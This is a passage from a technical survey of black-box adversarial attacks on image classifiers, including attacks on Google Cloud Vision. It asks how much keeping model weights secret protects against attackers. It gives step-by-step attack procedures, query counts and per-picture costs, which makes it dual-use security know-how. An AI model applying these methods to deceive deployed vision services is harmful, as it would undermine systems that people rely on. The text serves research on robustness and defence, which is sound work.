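A targeted attack is harder. If the attacker wants a service to label a picture of skiers as "dog", that label isn't on the list at the start, so there is no score to push up. Ilyas and colleagues solved this by working backwards. The attacker starts with a photograph of a dog and gradually turns it into the picture of the skiers, making sure that "dog" stays on the list:

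1. Move every pixel of the dog photograph to within half the brightness range of the corresponding pixel in the skiing picture.
2. Estimate the gradient of the "dog" score and take a step that raises it.
3. Tighten the limit slightly, so that the image has to look more like the skiers.
4. If "dog" drops off the list, try a smaller step. If that fails too, loosen the limit and tighten it more slowly from there.

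The attack ends when the image is within the perturbation budget of the skiing picture and "dog" is the top label.

When the model returns only labels, the attacker has no confidence score to raise and must build a substitute. Ilyas and colleagues add slight random noise to the current image 50 times and count how often the model returns the target label. An image well inside the "dog" region keeps its label under nearly all of the noise, while an image near the edge often loses it, so the count rises and falls much as a confidence score would. The attacker then runs the score-based attack with the count in place of the score. Each count takes 50 queries instead of one, and the median number of queries per attack rose by about the same factor, from 49,624 to 2.7 million.

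The table compares attacks on ImageNet classifiers at the same budget of 0.05.

| Method | Target returns | Attacker's goal | Target | Success | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square Attack | All scores | Any wrong class | ResNet-50 | 100% | 11 |
| Square Attack | All scores | Any wrong class | Inception v3 | 99.7% | 24 |
| Square Attack | All scores | Chosen class | Inception v3 | 100% | 2,859 |
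| Random-direction estimates | All scores | Chosen class | Inception v3 | 99.2% | 11,550 |
| Random-direction estimates | Top label and its score | Chosen class | Inception v3 | 93.6% | 49,624 |
| Random-direction estimates | Top label only | Chosen class | Inception v3 | 90% | 2.7 million |

At $1.50 per 1,000 queries, the attacks in the last three rows cost about $17, $74 and $4,050 per picture. Showing ten scores instead of one seems to make little difference. *Query-efficient Black-box Adversarial Examples* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2017), an earlier version of the same work, reports an average of 24,780 queries when the model shows all 1,000 scores and 104,342 when it shows only the top ten. That is about the same fourfold increase as for a single score. The extra queries apparently come from having to start with a picture of the target class, which the attacker must do in both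 cases.

Other label-only attacks follow the decision boundary more directly. The Boundary Attack, from 2017, starts with an image that the target model already misclassifies. It then alternates between steps along the boundary and steps towards the original image, keeping the result misclassified throughout. Because this kind of attack starts with a misclassified image, it can hardly fail to produce one, and further queries make the difference from the original smaller.

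In a comparison by Guo and colleagues, which takes some of its figures from other papers, the Boundary Attack needed an average of about 123,000 queries per image, and two later label-only attacks needed 71,000 and 30,000. SimBA, which uses the model's scores, needed fewer than 1,700 and changed the images less. For untargeted attacks on an undefended network, hiding the scores therefore increased the number of queries needed by a factor of roughly 20 to 100.

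### The attack on Google Cloud Vision

Ilyas and colleagues tried their method on Google Cloud Vision, a commercial service that labels customers' pictures. Unlike the Google service that Papernot and colleagues had attacked, Cloud Vision used Google's own model and data, and it chose from several thousand labels that Google didn't publish. It returned a varying number of labels per picture, up to ten, each with a score. The scores were not probabilities and did not add up to one.

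The example of the skiers and the dog comes from this attack. Google labelled the original picture "skiing" and "ski", among other things, but not "dog". Ilyas and colleagues began with a photograph that Google recognised as a dog and turned it into the skiing picture, with a final budget of 0.1 of the brightness range (about 26/255). The result still looked like the skiers, but Google's top labels for it were "Dog" (91%), "Dog like mammal" (87%) and "Snow" (84%). LabSix's *Partial Information Attacks on Real-world AI* (2017), a short announcement of the attack, included both images for download so that anyone could test them on Google's public demo.

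The number of queries used to make the published picture was not reported, but Juuti, Atli and Asokan (2019), in *Making targeted black-box evasion attacks effective and efficient*, estimate that it took about 170 gradient estimates and 20,000 queries, which would cost around $30. They also found that the picture no longer fooled the service by March 2019, after Google had retrained its model. Nobody reported whether a new picture would have been harder to make.

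A single picture shows that a targeted attack on the service was possible, but not how often one would succeed. Two later tests measured success rates for an easier goal, removing all of the top three labels that Google had originally given. Guo and colleagues ran SimBA on 50 random pictures and succeeded on 70% of them within 5,000 queries each. In one case, a picture of camera equipment came back labelled as guns. A label-only boundary attack succeeded on 25% with the same number of queries when it could change a picture no more than the largest change SimBA had needed. *Projection & Probability-Driven Black-Box Attack* (2020) reports 84% success on another 50 pictures. Its successful attacks took an average of 314 queries and cost about 50 cents per picture.

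The gap on Cloud Vision is unknown, but in the 2020 test it was at most 16 points for removing labels. The successes are also less meaningful than they would be on ImageNet, because Cloud Vision's labels overlap and a picture can lose its top three while keeping others that are still correct. An altered picture of a panda in the same test lost every label connected with pandas, but the service still described other parts of the image.

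### What hiding the scores achieves

In their experiment on a model that returned only the top class's score, Suya and colleagues adapted the Square Attack to start from an image of the target class, as Ilyas and colleagues had done. They allowed up to 100,000 queries per image for a targeted attack. Ilyas and colleagues' attack uses a fixed threshold to decide when to move closer to the original image, but the Square Attack got stuck with that rule. Suya and colleagues therefore made the threshold adjustable, halving it after ten failed attempts in a row.

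Their version succeeded on over 30% of images, but it did worse than SignFlip, a label-only attack, over most of the range. At 10,000 queries, the best label-only attack succeeded about 20% of the time, while attacks that used every score nearly always succeeded.

By these numbers, hiding most of the scores cuts a targeted attacker's success rate by about 70 to 80 percentage points at 10,000 queries. The true benefit is probably smaller, because attacks designed for such limited feedback are still immature. Better attacks would reduce it even if the service didn't change.

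Hiding scores also has no effect on transfer attacks, and returning only a short list of scores has little effect on untargeted query attacks. Against other attacks, hiding scores helps by making the attacker send many more queries. This costs the attacker more money and gives the owner more chances to notice thousands of nearly identical pictures from one customer. But it also takes information away from honest customers, who may want to know how confident the model is.

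### How many queries an attacker must make

The figures so far are upper limits, because they give the number of queries that some known attack needed, and a better attack might need fewer. An owner who relies on secrecy would want a lower limit, a number of queries below which no attack can succeed. Głuch and Urbanke (2020) set out to prove such limits in *Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks*. They treat black-box and white-box attacks as two ends of a scale measured in queries. An attacker with no queries knows nothing about the particular model, while one with infinitely many knows the model's answer to every input, which is as good as having the weights.

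Their attacker has unlimited computing power and knows the task, the correct labels and the training method, but not the training examples or any random choices made in training. It may ask the model for $q$ labels. Then, with no further queries, it must commit to a rule $p$ that moves every possible input by at most $\varepsilon$. Papernot and colleagues' attack with an imitation model also makes all its queries before deciding how to change the inputs it attacks.

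The rule succeeds if it causes at least half as many errors as the best attack with full knowledge of the model. For a classifier $f_S$ trained on examples $S$, this means

$$\mathrm{AR}(f_S, p) \ge \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{AR}(f_S, \varepsilon)$$

where the left side is the share of inputs misclassified under the rule and $\mathrm{AR}(f_S, \varepsilon)$ is the largest share that any attack within the budget could achieve. The query complexity is the smallest $q$ with which some attacker succeeds against at least 99% of the classifiers that training might produce.

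The lower limit comes from a counting argument. Each query has two possible answers, so $q$ queries can lead the attacker to at most $2^q$ different rules. Suppose that no single rule works against more than a share $s$ of the possible classifiers. Then $2^q$ rules together work against at most $2^q s$ of them. If the attacker may fail with probability $\kappa$, this has to reach $1-\kappa$, and so

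$$q \ge \log_2\frac{1-\kappa}{s}$$

For example, if no rule works against more than one classifier in a million, an attacker who wants to succeed 99% of the time needs at least 20 queries. Głuch and Urbanke describe this in terms of entropy, meaning how unpredictable the decision boundary is to someone who knows the training method but not the training examples. The more the boundary varies between training sets, the more queries the attacker needs.

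Głuch and Urbanke applied the argument to two artificial tasks. In one, the data lie on two parallel lines in a plane, one for each class, and a nearest-neighbour classifier gives each new point the label of the closest training example. The boundary wiggles between the lines, and its shape at any place depends only on the few examples nearby, so queries about one stretch reveal nothing about a distant one. They prove that an attacker needs a number of queries proportional to the number of training examples to come close enough to the white-box result. This provides real security, because the owner can raise the number of queries needed as high as desired by adding data.

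The protection depends on the classifier as well as the task. If the developer separates the same two lines with a single straight boundary, the attacker can find two points on that boundary by binary search, and then knows all of it. The number of queries no longer grows with the size of the training set.

In the other task, the two classes are concentric spheres in $d$ dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.3, and the classifier is a small neural network whose boundary is an ellipsoid. The network makes almost no errors on ordinary inputs, and the attacker cannot predict in which directions those errors lie, because the spheres are symmetric in every direction. Głuch and Urbanke argue that the number of queries an attacker needs grows at least in proportion to $d$. They prove this for a simplified version in which all the errors lie in one cap of the sphere, but extending the result to the actual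 network depends on a conjecture. Describing an ellipsoid takes about $d^2$ numbers, so they expect roughly $d^2$ queries to be enough for an attack.

### Why the theory does not certify today's networks

None of this gives a useful guarantee for an image classifier. One of the theorems does cover a broad class of training methods, and its limit grows with accuracy:

$$q \ge \log_2\frac{\eta}{3C\delta}$$

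Here $\delta$ is the ordinary error rate, $\eta$ is the error rate under the best attack, and $C$ measures how unevenly the ordinary errors fall across inputs. Inception v3 gets about 22% of ImageNet pictures wrong. Even with the favourable values $\eta = 1$ and $C = 1$, and ignoring that the theorem covers only two-class problems, the limit is 0.6 of a query. An error rate of one in a million would raise it to about 18 queries, still too few to hinder an attacker.

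The success of transfer attacks suggests that better proofs would not help much for ordinary networks. A transfer attack is the kind of rule that Głuch and Urbanke consider, but made without any queries. If one such rule works against half of the classifiers that training might produce, then $s$ is at least one half, and the counting argument can prove at most that an attacker needs one query. Separately trained image classifiers share so many weaknesses that their boundaries are fairly predictable in this sense.

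The definition also leaves out the most common kind of attack. It covers only attackers who find a rule that works for all inputs at once, but a real attacker usually wants to alter one particular picture and can keep querying until it works. Głuch and Urbanke acknowledge this as a separate question. An attacker might need a million queries to fool a nearest-neighbour classifier everywhere, but far fewer to fool it on a single input.

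One proposed defence, which an owner could add to any classifier, makes the decision boundary partly random and at most doubles the ordinary error rate. But the minimum number of queries it guarantees an attacker will need is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of dimensions, and that square root is about 388 for a standard ImageNet picture. Ignoring an unspecified constant, the guarantee exceeds one query only for changes smaller than 1/388 of the distance between the classes.

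*Black-box Certification and Learning under Adversarial Perturbations* (Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner, 2020) considers a customer who can only query a model and wants to check that it is robust. It shows that no finite number of queries is enough for some simple families of classifiers. It also shows that, for certain families, if an attacker could find every adversarial example with few queries, a developer could learn a robust classifier from a modest amount of data.

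## Public models combined with a few queries

Attackers can also use a hybrid attack, which queries the target to check the directions that surrogates provide. Hybrid attacks on undefended classifiers succeed almost every time, often in fewer than ten queries. This success is the strongest evidence that keeping weights secret does little to protect such models.

### GFCS

One of the simplest hybrid attacks is GFCS ("Gradient First, Coimage Second"), which Lord, Mueller and Bertinetto (2022) introduced in *Attacking Deep Networks with Surrogate-Based Adversarial Black-Box Methods is Easy*. The attacker needs at least one surrogate and a target that returns class scores. The attack tries to raise this loss:

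$$L_f(x) = f_{2}(x) - f_{1}(x)$$

Here $f_1$ and $f_2$ are a network's scores for the two classes that the target currently ranks first and second. If the target gives "dog" a score of 9 and "cat" a score of 6, its loss is −3, and the label changes when the loss rises above zero. The attack goes as follows:

1. Compute the gradient of this loss on a surrogate.
2. Move the image a fixed distance in that direction, pull it back inside the perturbation budget if necessary, and query the target. If the target's loss has risen, keep the change.
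3. If the loss has not risen, try the same step in the opposite direction.
4. If neither step helps, try the other surrogates. If none of them helps, draw random directions from among those that change a surrogate's scores, and test each one both ways until one works.
5. After any successful step, go back to the surrogates' gradients. Stop when the target's label changes.

In the example, suppose the first step changes the target's scores to 8 for "dog" and 6.5 for "cat". The loss has risen from −3 to −1.5, so the attacker keeps the change.

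The random directions in step 4 are better than random noise. The attacker gives each of the surrogate's class scores a random weight between −1 and 1, collected in a vector $w$, and computes the gradient of the weighted sum:

$$q = \frac{\nabla_x\left(w^{\top}s(x)\right)}{\left\lVert\nabla_x\left(w^{\top}s(x)\right)\right\rVert_2}$$

where $s(x)$ is the surrogate's list of scores. An ImageNet network has 1,000 scores, so for small changes to a given image, at most 1,000 independent directions affect them. Inception v3 takes 268,203 input values, and nearly all the other directions do nothing. If the target responded to exactly the same directions as the surrogate, a random choice among them would typically be about 16 times better aligned with the target's gradient than random noise. (The factor is the square root of 268,203/1,000.)

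Lord and colleagues tested GFCS on three standard networks, using 2,000 ImageNet pictures per network that it classified correctly. An attack succeeded if it caused any wrong answer within 10,000 queries. They limited the straight-line distance between the original and altered images instead of the change to each value. The limit was 12.3 for a 224 × 224 picture with brightness from 0 to 1, which is about 8/255 per value if the change is spread evenly.

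| Target | Success, one surrogate | Median queries | Success without step 4, one surrogate | Success without step 4, four surrogates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 99.90% | 6 | 58.55% | 98.65% |
| ResNet-50 | 99.85% | 4 | 75.90% | 96.50% |
| Inception v3 | 98.60% | 18 | 38.25% | 80.20% |

The only surrogate was ResNet-152, a deeper version of ResNet-50, one of the targets. Each step had a length of 2, so an attack that took four queries moved the image by at most 8. Half of the images used against ResNet-50 therefore needed no more than two thirds of the permitted change.

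The last two columns show how much the extra search in step 4 adds. Without it, the attacker still queries the target to check each step, but gives up when no surrogate's gradient helps in either direction. With one surrogate, step 4 raises the success rate by 24 to 60 percentage points. With four surrogates, the full attack succeeds on at least 99.4% of pictures, and step 4 accounts for only about 1, 3 and 19 points of that. Additional public models can thus remove much of the need for extra queries.

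Most pictures hardly needed step 4. When they did, it typically used about ten times as many queries as the gradient steps.

Lord and colleagues also tested whether an attacker could replace the surrogate during the attack with a fixed list of good directions prepared beforehand. They collected adversarial directions from many images, extracted the most common patterns, and tried these one by one on new images. The patterns did about as well as the smooth waves that Guo and colleagues used in SimBA, but much worse than GFCS. The surrogate is apparently useful because it gives a new gradient for each image at each step.

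Earlier hybrid attacks had looked weaker partly because of poor settings. One of them, SimBA-ODS, needed a median of 117 queries on VGG-16 with its original step size, but only 15 with a step ten times as long. Anyone who tested the attack with the original settings would have overestimated how much secrecy protects a model.

### BASES

GFCS uses one surrogate at a time. BASES, which Cai, Song and colleagues (2022) describe in *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search*, attacks up to 20 surrogates together and adjusts how much each one counts. It has two loops. The inner loop runs projected gradient descent on the surrogates, without querying the target, to find the permitted image that minimises a weighted loss:

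$$x^*(w) = \arg\min_{x'} \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\,L(f_i(x'), y^*)$$

Here $y^*$ is the class the attacker wants, $f_i$ is surrogate $i$ and $w_i$ is its weight. The loss $L$ is how far the highest-scoring other class is ahead of $y^*$, so a lower loss is better for the attacker and a negative loss means success. The outer loop sends the image to the target model and adjusts the $w_i$ to reduce that model's loss.

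Suppose an attacker with 20 surrogates wants the target to label a picture of a butterfly as a primate. The first three queries are as follows:

1. All the surrogates start with a weight of 0.05. The attacker computes an image that fools this equal mixture and sends it to the target. If the answer is "primate", the attack is over. Suppose instead that "butterfly" still leads by 2.0.
2. The attacker raises the first surrogate's weight to 0.055, rescales all the weights to add up to 1, computes a new image and sends it. "Butterfly" now leads by 1.4.
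3. The attacker lowers the first surrogate's weight to 0.045 instead and does the same. "Butterfly" leads by 2.3.

The attacker keeps the weights and image from the second query and moves on to the next surrogate. The outer loop searches over 20 numbers, while an attacker who changes the pixels directly has to search over about 150,000.

Cai and colleagues tested this on 1,000 pictures, each with a wrong class chosen in advance, with a perturbation limit of 16/255. They stopped BASES after 50 queries and allowed the other attacks up to 500. All three attacks in the table used the same 20 surrogate models.

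| Target | BASES | GFCS | Equal weights once, then Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 95.9%, 3.0 queries | 89.1%, 101 queries | 64.7%, 34 queries |
| DenseNet-121 | 99.4%, 1.8 queries | 95.2%, 76 queries | 83.8%, 25 queries |
| ResNeXt-50 | 99.7%, 1.8 queries | 92.9%, 86 queries | 84.3%, 25 queries |

In the last column, the attacker uses the surrogates only for the first query and then switches to the Square Attack. On DenseNet-121, the first query fooled the target on 75.5% of pictures, and the Square Attack fooled it on about a third of the rest. BASES did better by using the surrogates throughout. On VGG-19, BASES's success rate rose from 54% after the first query to 96% after 50, so using the target's answers added 42 points to the success rate from transfer alone.

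The choice of wrong class had little effect on how often BASES succeeded. On 100 pictures, it succeeded 97% of the time even when the target was the class that DenseNet-121 gave the lowest probability.

The attack depends on having many varied surrogates. With ten, it still succeeded on 98% of pictures against DenseNet-121, but with four it did much worse on all three targets. With 20, computing one image took about 18 seconds on a consumer graphics card, so an average attack on VGG-19 needed about a minute of computing and three queries.

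Cai and colleagues also let the attacker use the target's true gradient to adjust how much weight each surrogate received, and this worked no better than using the target's answers. The comparison is limited because the attacker could use the gradient only to choose the mixture of surrogates, whereas a normal white-box attacker would use it to change the pixels directly.

### How small the gap is

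These success rates are so high that knowing the models' weights would hardly have helped the attacker. For untargeted attacks with GFCS and one surrogate, the white-box/black-box gap is at most 0.1 points on VGG-16, 0.15 on ResNet-50 and 1.4 on Inception v3. For targeted attacks with BASES, it is at most 4.1, 0.6 and 0.3 points on the three networks in the table.

The Square Attack had already shown that the gap between white-box and black-box success is small for untargeted attacks at a perturbation budget of 4/255. Hybrid attacks mostly reduce the number of queries a black-box attack needs, especially when the attacker wants a particular wrong class. For targeted attacks, the Square Attack took a median of 2,859 queries on Inception v3, while BASES, a hybrid attack, took an average of two or three on other networks at a slightly larger perturbation budget.

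Charging for queries and monitoring them offer little defence against an attack that needs so few. At Google's 2019 price, six queries cost about a cent. An owner who watches for thousands of nearly identical pictures from one customer would probably not notice three of them.

Both budgets were larger than RobustBench's 4/255. Lord and colleagues repeated their test with a distance limit of 5, which is about 3/255 per value if the change is spread evenly. GFCS was still the best attack at low query counts, but with a single surrogate its success rate levelled off slightly below that of some slower attacks.

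### Google Cloud Vision

Cai and colleagues also tried BASES on Google Cloud Vision. They picked 100 pictures that the service labelled correctly and allowed changes of up to 12/255 to each pixel value. BASES succeeded on 91% with an average of 2.9 queries and cost less than half a cent per picture. TREMBA, an earlier hybrid attack, needed about 8 queries in a similar test.

However, Cai and colleagues used a lenient measure of success, counting any change in the service's top label. For example, changing a dog picture's top label from "Dog" to "Dog like mammal" would count, even though the service still recognised the animal. The 91% therefore isn't comparable with the 70% and 84% that query attacks achieved when they had to remove all of the top three labels, or with the 23% average in Mao and colleagues' test, which used lists of acceptable labels and no queries.

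Later tests on Baidu's image-recognition service used stricter goals. *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (2025) measures both how often the correct label loses first place and how often it drops out of the top five. *DP-TRAE* (2025) required the top three categories to be wrong. Its method, designed to protect private photographs from automatic recognition, computes a perturbation on a surrogate and then improves it with a limited number of queries. It succeeded on 92% of 50 pictures, in many cases before using all its queries. A hybrid attack can therefore do more to a commercial service than reorder its labels, though 50 pictures are too few for a precise success rate.

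Evidence for targeted attacks on commercial classifiers is thinner. *Everywhere Attack* (2025) shows a few images that Cloud Vision labelled as the attacker's chosen class, including one labelled "American lobster" with 89% confidence. The images were made using surrogate models, without querying the service. A few published examples aren't enough to estimate how often such an attack would work.

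### Whether the conditions are realistic

Lord and colleagues say it is controversial whether a real attacker would have both surrogates and class scores, and they don't take a side. They were mainly interested in what the attack reveals about networks. If one network's gradients are so useful against another, the two must have learned similar things.

All but one of the laboratory targets were also undefended. The exception was an Inception v3 that its developers had adversarially trained against single-step attacks, and Lord and colleagues fooled it efficiently with GFCS too. That network was a weak test, because multi-step white-box attacks also break it. *RobustBlack* (2024) examines black-box attacks against stronger defences, which are much harder to overcome.

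The attacks may also have been easier because the surrogates in both studies were trained on ImageNet, like the laboratory targets. In *On Transfer-based Universal Attacks in Pure Black-box Setting*, Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues (2025) object that many transfer attacks implicitly rely on the target's training data and on knowing how many classes it has. An attacker facing a proprietary model may know neither. The Cloud Vision test partly answers this objection, because Google had disclosed neither its training data nor its full list of labels. However, it does so only for the easier goal of changing the top label.

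### Targets that return only labels

Cai and colleagues found a simple way to attack a target that doesn't reveal its scores. They ran BASES against their own copy of VGG-19 and saved the image from every round. Then they sent these images to the target one after another until it returned the class they wanted, using its answers only to decide when to stop.

The test used 100 pictures and six target models. Five targets assigned the attacker's chosen class to nearly every picture. The sixth, a large vision transformer (ViT-L-16), did so for 18% of pictures after the first altered image and 63% by the end. Only one of the attacker's 20 surrogate models was a vision transformer, so the attacker had little that resembled this target. Hiding scores gave almost no protection to targets similar to the surrogates, but it may have helped protect ViT-L-16.

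*Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors* (Ma, Xu and colleagues, 2025) presents a more flexible method called Prior-OPT. The attacker picks a direction $\theta$ and measures how far the image must move along it before the label changes. The attacker finds this distance, $g(\theta)$, by binary search, which takes several queries. For example, if the label is correct at a distance of 10 and wrong at 20, the attacker tries 15 next. The attacker then looks for a way to turn $\theta$ that shortens the distance.

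Testing a random turn takes one query. The attacker moves the image the old distance along the new direction. If the label is now wrong, the boundary is closer than before and the turn helps, but the answer doesn't show by how much. Turns suggested by surrogates are likely to be more useful, so the attacker measures their effect precisely with a full binary search. The combined estimate is

$$v = \sum_{i=1}^{s}\frac{g(\theta+\sigma p_i)-g(\theta)}{\sigma}\,p_i + \frac{g(\theta+\sigma r)-g(\theta)}{\sigma}\,r$$

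where $p_i$ are the directions from $s$ surrogates, $r$ combines all the random directions into one, and $\sigma$ is a small number. The attacker turns $\theta$ the opposite way to $v$. A surrogate that predicts the target badly gets a weight near zero, so it wastes some queries but does not mislead the attacker.

Even a poor surrogate can help. By Ma and colleagues' formulas, 200 random directions on a 224 × 224 picture give a gradient estimate whose cosine similarity to the true gradient is typically 0.03. If one of the 200 directions comes instead from a surrogate with a cosine similarity of 0.1, the estimate's similarity rises to about 0.10. This may explain why hybrid attacks work so well even though Liu and colleagues found that different ImageNet models have almost perpendicular gradients.

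Ma and colleagues also tested a target trained on different data from the surrogates. The target was CLIP, a public OpenAI model that learned to match pictures with captions from the internet, while the surrogates had all learned from ImageNet. They used CLIP as a classifier by having it choose the best match among 1,000 class names. The attacker saw only labels, could succeed with any wrong answer, and had the same kind of distance limit as in the GFCS test.

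| Surrogates | Success after 1,000 queries | After 5,000 | After 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.4% | 17.4% | 19.4% |
| ResNet-50 | 23.4% | 47.3% | 51.4% |
| ResNet-50 and ConViT | 31.3% | 68.3% | 73.4% |
| Five networks | 39.2% | 85.9% | 89.8% |

Surrogates trained on other data are therefore still useful, and using several works much better than using one. But the attack is far slower than GFCS is against ordinary ImageNet models. If a white-box attack succeeded every time, its success rate would be about 61 points higher than this attack's at 1,000 queries and 10 points higher at 10,000. Secrecy would protect this model reasonably well if the service strictly limited how often a customer could query it, but not very well otherwise.

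The surrogates probably contribute less than the table suggests. The first row comes from Sign-OPT, the attack that Prior-OPT extends, but Sign-OPT isn't the best attack without surrogates. On Inception v4, another network, the changes GeoDA needed after 2,000 queries were less than half as large as Sign-OPT's. Ma and colleagues also used only pictures that CLIP and all five surrogates classified correctly, which may have favoured the surrogates.

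For targeted attacks with label-only feedback, surrogates helped mainly at first. Against a transformer called GC ViT, two surrogates raised Prior-OPT's success at 5,000 queries from 8.5% to 24.7%. By 20,000 queries, the attack succeeded about 61% of the time with or without them, though a variant with two surrogates reached 66%. One difficulty is that a direction leading to "dog" on the target may lead to another class on the surrogate, so the attacker has to aim for a substitute class on the surrogate.

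The random directions were essential in this test too. When Ma and colleagues used only the surrogates' directions, the success rate stalled at 2.3% with one surrogate and 12.7% with two, however many queries they added. GFCS without its fallback had shown the same pattern. Surrogates provide good guesses, but the attacker needs another source of directions when those fail.

*Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (2025) presents PARS-OPT, another label-only hybrid attack. It also combines directions from several surrogates, and is designed to reach a small perturbation in fewer queries.

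### One general model as the surrogate

An attacker who has no models trained for the target's task can use a general one. Xu, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *One Surrogate to Fool Them All*, use CLIP as the surrogate and need no pictures from the target's training set. Their attack, UnivIntruder, produces one perturbation for each wrong class, and the attacker can add that perturbation to any picture.

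The attacker gives CLIP the names of the target's classes and a public set of other pictures. If the chosen class is "hen", the attacker searches for a pattern that moves CLIP's internal representation of many pictures towards the word "hen" and away from the other class names. Random changes of size, angle and position during the search keep the pattern from relying on quirks of CLIP. At a budget of 16/255 and without any queries, the finished pattern made an undefended ResNet return the chosen class for 78% of ImageNet pictures.

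Xu and colleagues then used such a pattern as the starting point for a label-only query attack on ResNet-50, which reduced the number of queries by nearly 80%. They say a targeted attack of this kind usually takes 10,000 to 50,000 queries, so the attacker may still need a few thousand. Lacking the target's data is evidently less of an obstacle than it was, although CLIP's enormous training set probably contains many pictures similar to those in ImageNet.

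The method needs the target's class names. When Xu and colleagues gave CLIP only the chosen class, success on ImageNet fell from 63–85%, depending on the target, to 14–25%. But an owner would gain little from keeping the exact names secret, because replacing them with vaguer descriptions, such as "jet-powered aircraft" for "airplane", lowered success by less than five percentage points.

### Newer network designs

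Most of the targets that were fooled within a few queries were convolutional networks designed before 2018. In *Discovering Natural Transformation Vulnerabilities in Black-Box Vision Models*, Song, Go and Jung (2026) compared several attacks on newer designs, allowing at most 100 queries per image. One of them, the hybrid MCGAttack, trains an image generator on surrogate models and then adapts it to the target's outputs.

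MCGAttack fooled ResNet-50 on 83% of pictures, using about four queries for each success. On ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, the rate was 49%. On two transformers and two Mamba networks (a more recent alternative to transformers), the rate was between 21% and 32%.

These low rates don't prove that secrecy protects newer models. MCGAttack is only one hybrid, and Song and colleagues did not test GFCS or BASES. The low rates may also reflect a poor match between the surrogates and the targets, which an attacker could fix by downloading newer public models. The near-zero gap is firmly established only for older designs until someone tests the strongest hybrids on newer ones with well-matched surrogates.

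Song and colleagues' own attack uses public models differently. A language model suggests changes to the background, weather or materials in a picture, and an image editor makes them. The attack then uses the target's scores to choose which suggestions to combine. Within 100 queries, it fooled the same five newer networks on 78% to 91% of pictures, with an average of 11 to 14 queries per success and no surrogate classifier. The edits go far beyond any normal perturbation budget, so the result doesn't measure the gap as defined here, but an attacker who only needs a believable picture has no reason to stay within that budget. The language model that suggested the edits also judged whether the main object was still recognisable.

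## Adversarially trained models and the choice of surrogate

The attacks described so far succeed because ordinary classifiers are very fragile. Adversarial training makes classifiers much less fragile, and having the weights helps an attacker a great deal against models trained this way. In one comparison, the best white-box attack on an adversarially trained ResNet-50 succeeded on 44% of images, while the best black-box attack succeeded on 16%.

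Not every defence has this effect. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) tested nine defences against black-box attackers who adapted to each one. On each of two image sets, seven of the nine improved accuracy under attack by less than 25%.

### Black-box attacks on nine defended models

Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy wrote *RobustBlack* because researchers mostly test new black-box attacks on undefended models, often with large perturbation budgets. They instead followed RobustBench's rules, using 5,000 ImageNet images, limiting perturbations to 4/255, and counting any wrong answer as a successful attack.

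They first ran 13 attacks on two ResNet-50s, one undefended and one adversarially trained. All the surrogates were undefended. BASES, the hybrid attack that adjusts a mixture of surrogates, succeeded on 81.1% of images against the undefended network and 2.8% against the adversarially trained one. TREMBA, another hybrid, fell from 89.6% to 3.6%. LGV, the strongest transfer attack, fell from 90.1% to less than 3%.

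They then attacked nine defended models from the RobustBench ranking. Three were ResNets with standard adversarial training. Four were much larger networks (two Swin transformers and two ConvNeXts) whose developers had added heavy data augmentation and extensive pretraining. The other two were a small vision transformer with convolutional first layers and a combination of one robust and one undefended network.

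They measured the white-box rate with AutoAttack, RobustBench's standard test. It runs three gradient-based attacks and the Square Attack, and counts a picture as a success if any of the four fools the model. The table gives success rates at 4/255 for five of the targets. The last column is AutoAttack's rate minus the best black-box rate.

| Target | AutoAttack | Square Attack | BASES, undefended surrogates | BASES, robust surrogates | Gap in points |
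|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 50.53% | 20.58% | 2.36% | 11.95% | 30.0 |
| ResNet-50 | 43.84% | 16.05% | 2.83% | – | 27.8 |
| WideResNet-50-2 | 42.87% | 15.09% | 2.35% | – | 27.8 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 25.95% | 8.56% | 1.16% | 12.02% | 13.9 |
| Swin-L | 25.98% | 8.65% | 1.26% | 12.55% | 13.4 |

The Square Attack left a gap of at most 0.3 points against an undefended ResNet-50 at the same budget, though Andriushchenko and colleagues allowed it 10,000 queries per image and Djilani and colleagues allowed only 1,000.

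The gap is smaller for the two large models because white-box attacks succeed less often against them, which leaves fewer successes for secrecy to prevent. The gap can't exceed the white-box success rate, which is only 26% for Swin-L. At this budget, a white-box attack fools an undefended network on nearly every picture, so adversarial training lowered the attacker's success rate on Swin-L by about 74 points, and secrecy lowered it by another 13. For ResNet-50, training lowered it by about 56 points and secrecy by 28.

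A model's rank against white-box attacks doesn't always match its rank against black-box ones. Of the nine models, the one combining a robust and an undefended network had the lowest AutoAttack success rate, at 25.48%. But BASES with undefended surrogates fooled it on 4.77% of pictures, almost four times the rate for Swin-L. Djilani and colleagues suspect that the undefended network makes the combination vulnerable to attacks from similar surrogates.

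Robust models also become easier to fool as the perturbation budget grows. TREMBA's success rate on the adversarially trained ResNet-50 rose from 3.6% at 4/255 to 9.5% at 8/255 and 32.7% at 16/255. The paper doesn't report white-box AutoAttack's success rate at 16/255, so the gap between the two attacks at that budget is unknown. It could well be wider, since AutoAttack's success rate would probably rise steeply too.

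### Why robust models need better directions

A rough calculation shows why adversarial training makes the weights more valuable. It uses the surrogate from the earlier example, whose perturbation is a tenth as effective as a white-box one.

Against an undefended classifier, a white-box attack might need to change each pixel value by 0.3/255 to turn "dog" into "cat". A perturbation computed on a surrogate might have to be ten times larger, or 3/255, which still fits within a budget of 4/255. Suppose adversarial training raises the change needed by the white-box attack to 3/255. That attack still succeeds, but the surrogate's perturbation would now have to be 30/255, which exceeds the budget. To fool this model within the budget, the attacker needs a perturbation at least three quarters as effective as the white-box one.

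The calculation treats the loss as linear, which is only approximately true. But it explains how the same surrogate can be nearly as useful as the weights for attacking one model and almost useless for attacking another. It also suggests that an attacker could recover much of the lost effectiveness by using a surrogate that resembles the target more closely.

### Real protection or immature attacks

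The wide gap could mean that secrecy protects robust models, or that researchers haven't yet developed good black-box attacks on them. In the second case, the gap will shrink as the attacks improve.

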